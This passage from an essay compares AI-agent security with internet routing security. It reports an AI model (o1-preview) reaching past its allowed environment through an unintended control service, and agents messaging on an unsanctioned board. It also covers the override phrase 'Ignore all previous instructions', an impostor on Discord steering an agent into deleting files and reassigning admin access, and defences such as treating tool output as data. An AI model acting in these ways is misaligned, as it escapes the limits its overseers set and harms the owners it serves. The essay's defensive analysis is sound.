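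The result for changes to records also shows the trouble with fixed rules. Nguyen and Husain's rule lets an outside organisation read records but never change them. That makes sense in their example, where one organisation tells another to mark a student as graduated. But when firm A books a flight through firm B, B has to change its own records at A's request, and the same rule would block the booking. A rule that allowed bookings but blocked tampering would again depend on what each request means.

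The simulation ran in a single process, where one program could monitor every call between organisations, so the researchers left out signed permissions. They say a real deployment would need them. The experiment therefore doesn't test what A, B and C need most, which is a permission that can be passed between companies that can't see each other's systems.

Whenever a company changes its model or system prompt, it has to update the approved record, or its partners will refuse its agents. Address holders have to keep their ROAs current in the same way, and the history of loose and missing ROAs suggests that many companies would fall behind or approve too much. In the released version of the software, the report on what an agent is running comes from the computer that runs it, so an attacker who controls that computer can falsify the report. Bucknall and colleagues add that the weaknesses a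 protocol must handle can change within months, as vendors update their models. The stability conditions for routing are also harder to apply to agents, because they assume that each network ranks its options consistently.

Routing has always depended less on identity than this objection assumes, since a correctly identified operator can still leak a route. Certificates help establish which company is responsible for an agent and which model it was running when something went wrong, but they don't justify giving the agent more authority. A company should base that authority on the damage the agent could do if someone misled it.

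### Powerful stewards and fast vendors

Security may spread faster among AI agents than it has in internet routing. Agent protocols have a few powerful stewards in the Agentic AI Foundation, and a change to an official development kit reaches every new program built with it. OpenAI began supporting MCP about four months after Anthropic released it.

Growth helps too. Supporters of RPKI mostly had to persuade existing networks, but much of the agent software of the next few years hasn't been written yet. Suppose MCP's maintainers had introduced a secure default when there were 70,000 servers, no owner of an old server upgraded, and the total then grew to 280,000. Three-quarters of all servers would be secure. However, the 70,000 insecure servers would still be running, and an attacker needs only one that holds something valuable.

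The same speed also spreads mistakes. According to Reid and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. Coding agents had written most of those. The vendor of a popular coding agent could therefore make many new servers safer by changing the code the agent writes by default, but a flaw in that default would spread just as widely. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built from one specification share its faults and can all fail together. Routing has some protection because networks use routers from different vendors. The damaged message of May 2025 broke connections only between certain vendors' routers.

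Controlling the software doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. A powerful vendor can distribute a repair quickly, but it must first have one that works. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the system prompts of OpenAI's models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. OpenAI needed no other company's agreement to change its models. After it introduced a defence, attackers still found ways to exploit the same confusion between a developer's instructions and a user's text.

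MCP's maintainers took only eight months to replace their error-prone way of registering clients, so the lesson that adoption takes decades probably doesn't apply to agents. But they kept the old method as a fallback, so the lesson about old versions still applies. A steward who introduces a secure default should announce at the same time when the insecure one will stop working.

Powerful companies could also take on the role that large carriers play in routing. Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things. The shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the payment. A card network that refused payments from unidentified agents could protect every shop that takes its cards, including those that check nothing. This would work only for payments, but fraud costs the most there, and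 the card industry's rules also first spread HTTPS.

### Agents that meet outside any protocol

A network that wants to exchange traffic with the rest of the Internet has little choice but to use BGP or buy service from a network that does. Agents have no comparable bottleneck. Reid and colleagues describe customers' agents that contact a company through its website, by email or by telephone, where the company expects a person. The company may believe it controls every agent in its system even though an outsider's agent has already become part of that system.

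Agents can also set up their own meeting places. In the AI Village, an experiment in which models from leading developers share an environment, the agents had the task of interacting with agents outside the experiment. They built a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and put contact details in files that other agents could read. When exchanges went badly, they revised their rules for making contact. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

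An ordinary chat service may lack even the most basic identity check. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which reports a set of attacks on working agents, describes one on Discord. An impostor took the display name of an agent's owner and opened a new private channel. The agent had earlier flagged the impostor's behaviour as suspicious, but it couldn't see that history in the new channel. It accepted the impostor as its owner and obeyed instructions to delete files and reassign administrator access.

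The paper suggests writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. This resembles a router's check that the AS number configured for a neighbour matches the first AS number in the path. Both take little effort and need no one else's cooperation. But a language model might ignore its instructions, so a separate program should compare the IDs.

Reputation is also harder to establish among agents. A registry assigns each AS number to a known holder, but anyone can run thousands of copies of an agent. Otsuka and colleagues say that nobody can ensure a running copy is unique without tying it to particular hardware. One party could pose as many agents and have them recommend one another, which Reid and colleagues identify as a threat to shared reputation scores. Public lists of careful and careless operators work in routing partly because operators can't easily take on a new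 identity. A similar list for agents would have to rate the companies behind the agents.

For agents that interact with unknown parties on the open Internet, Reid and colleagues recommend that a company distrust every counterpart by default, limit the tools its own agents can use, treat anything from an outside tool as data rather than instructions, and cap how many actions an agent can take. These measures mostly protect the company that adopts them.

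Of the four objections, this one weakens the comparison most. A false route can't easily get around the large carriers, but if a company refuses an agent on A2A, the agent's owner can try the company's email address instead. A company can reduce the incentive to do so by allowing refunds, account changes and transfers of personal data only through a channel with checks. Informal channels could still handle low-risk requests, such as questions about opening hours.

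### Is a hijack a form of reward hacking?

Williams-King and colleagues draw a different lesson from BGP, comparing routing under misaligned incentives to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a task without doing what its designers intended. In their account, network operators jointly compute the shortest route between every pair of addresses, but a malicious operator can divert other people's traffic by announcing a false route that seems ideal. They conclude that somebody must verify the results of such computations, and they favour a version of BGP that uses cryptography to make routes harder to forge.

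The AI example is OpenAI's o1-preview. In a security test, the model had to break into a program and retrieve a secret text called a flag, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control service it was not meant to use, and started the program through it.

The comparison between BGP hijacks and reward hacking is weak. Reward hacking requires a score that somebody chose as a substitute for the real goal, and BGP has no common score. The paper assumes that "the shortest route wins", but routers compare local preference before path length. A hijacker who forges an origin sends false information to other operators' routers, which is closer to fraud than to exploiting a badly chosen goal. Pakistan Telecom and Rcom both seem to have exported their false routes by mistake.

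Other tricks in routing fit the comparison with AI agents much better. A transit provider can delete its own number from a path to win traffic, and some providers passed Cloudflare's test by blocking only the test address. In both cases an operator did well on a measure while defeating its purpose. Signed paths would expose the deleted number. Cloudflare could make its test harder to cheat by using addresses that providers can't predict.

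Williams-King and colleagues also use routing as an example of security added too late. They say that, short of an expensive redesign, the only option is to build a secure layer on top. This is too pessimistic, because operators added origin validation late without redesigning BGP, and it has sharply reduced how far many false routes spread.

Verifying results is sound advice, but it wouldn't be enough even in the paper's own example. A flag that the model obtained through the control service would still be correct, so a grader who checked only the result would have approved it and missed the fault in how the model got it. Similarly, B's agent can send A a genuine flight confirmation after giving the passport number to C.

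A check therefore has to cover the steps as well as the result. Williams-King and colleagues hope that an AI system could prove its proposed action is harmless, and that simple code could then verify the proof. They acknowledge that such a proof would involve human intentions, which are hard to express formally. A much less ambitious safeguard is a list of the machines a model may contact, or the firms that may receive a record. Such a list can't establish that an action is harmless, but people already know how to write one.
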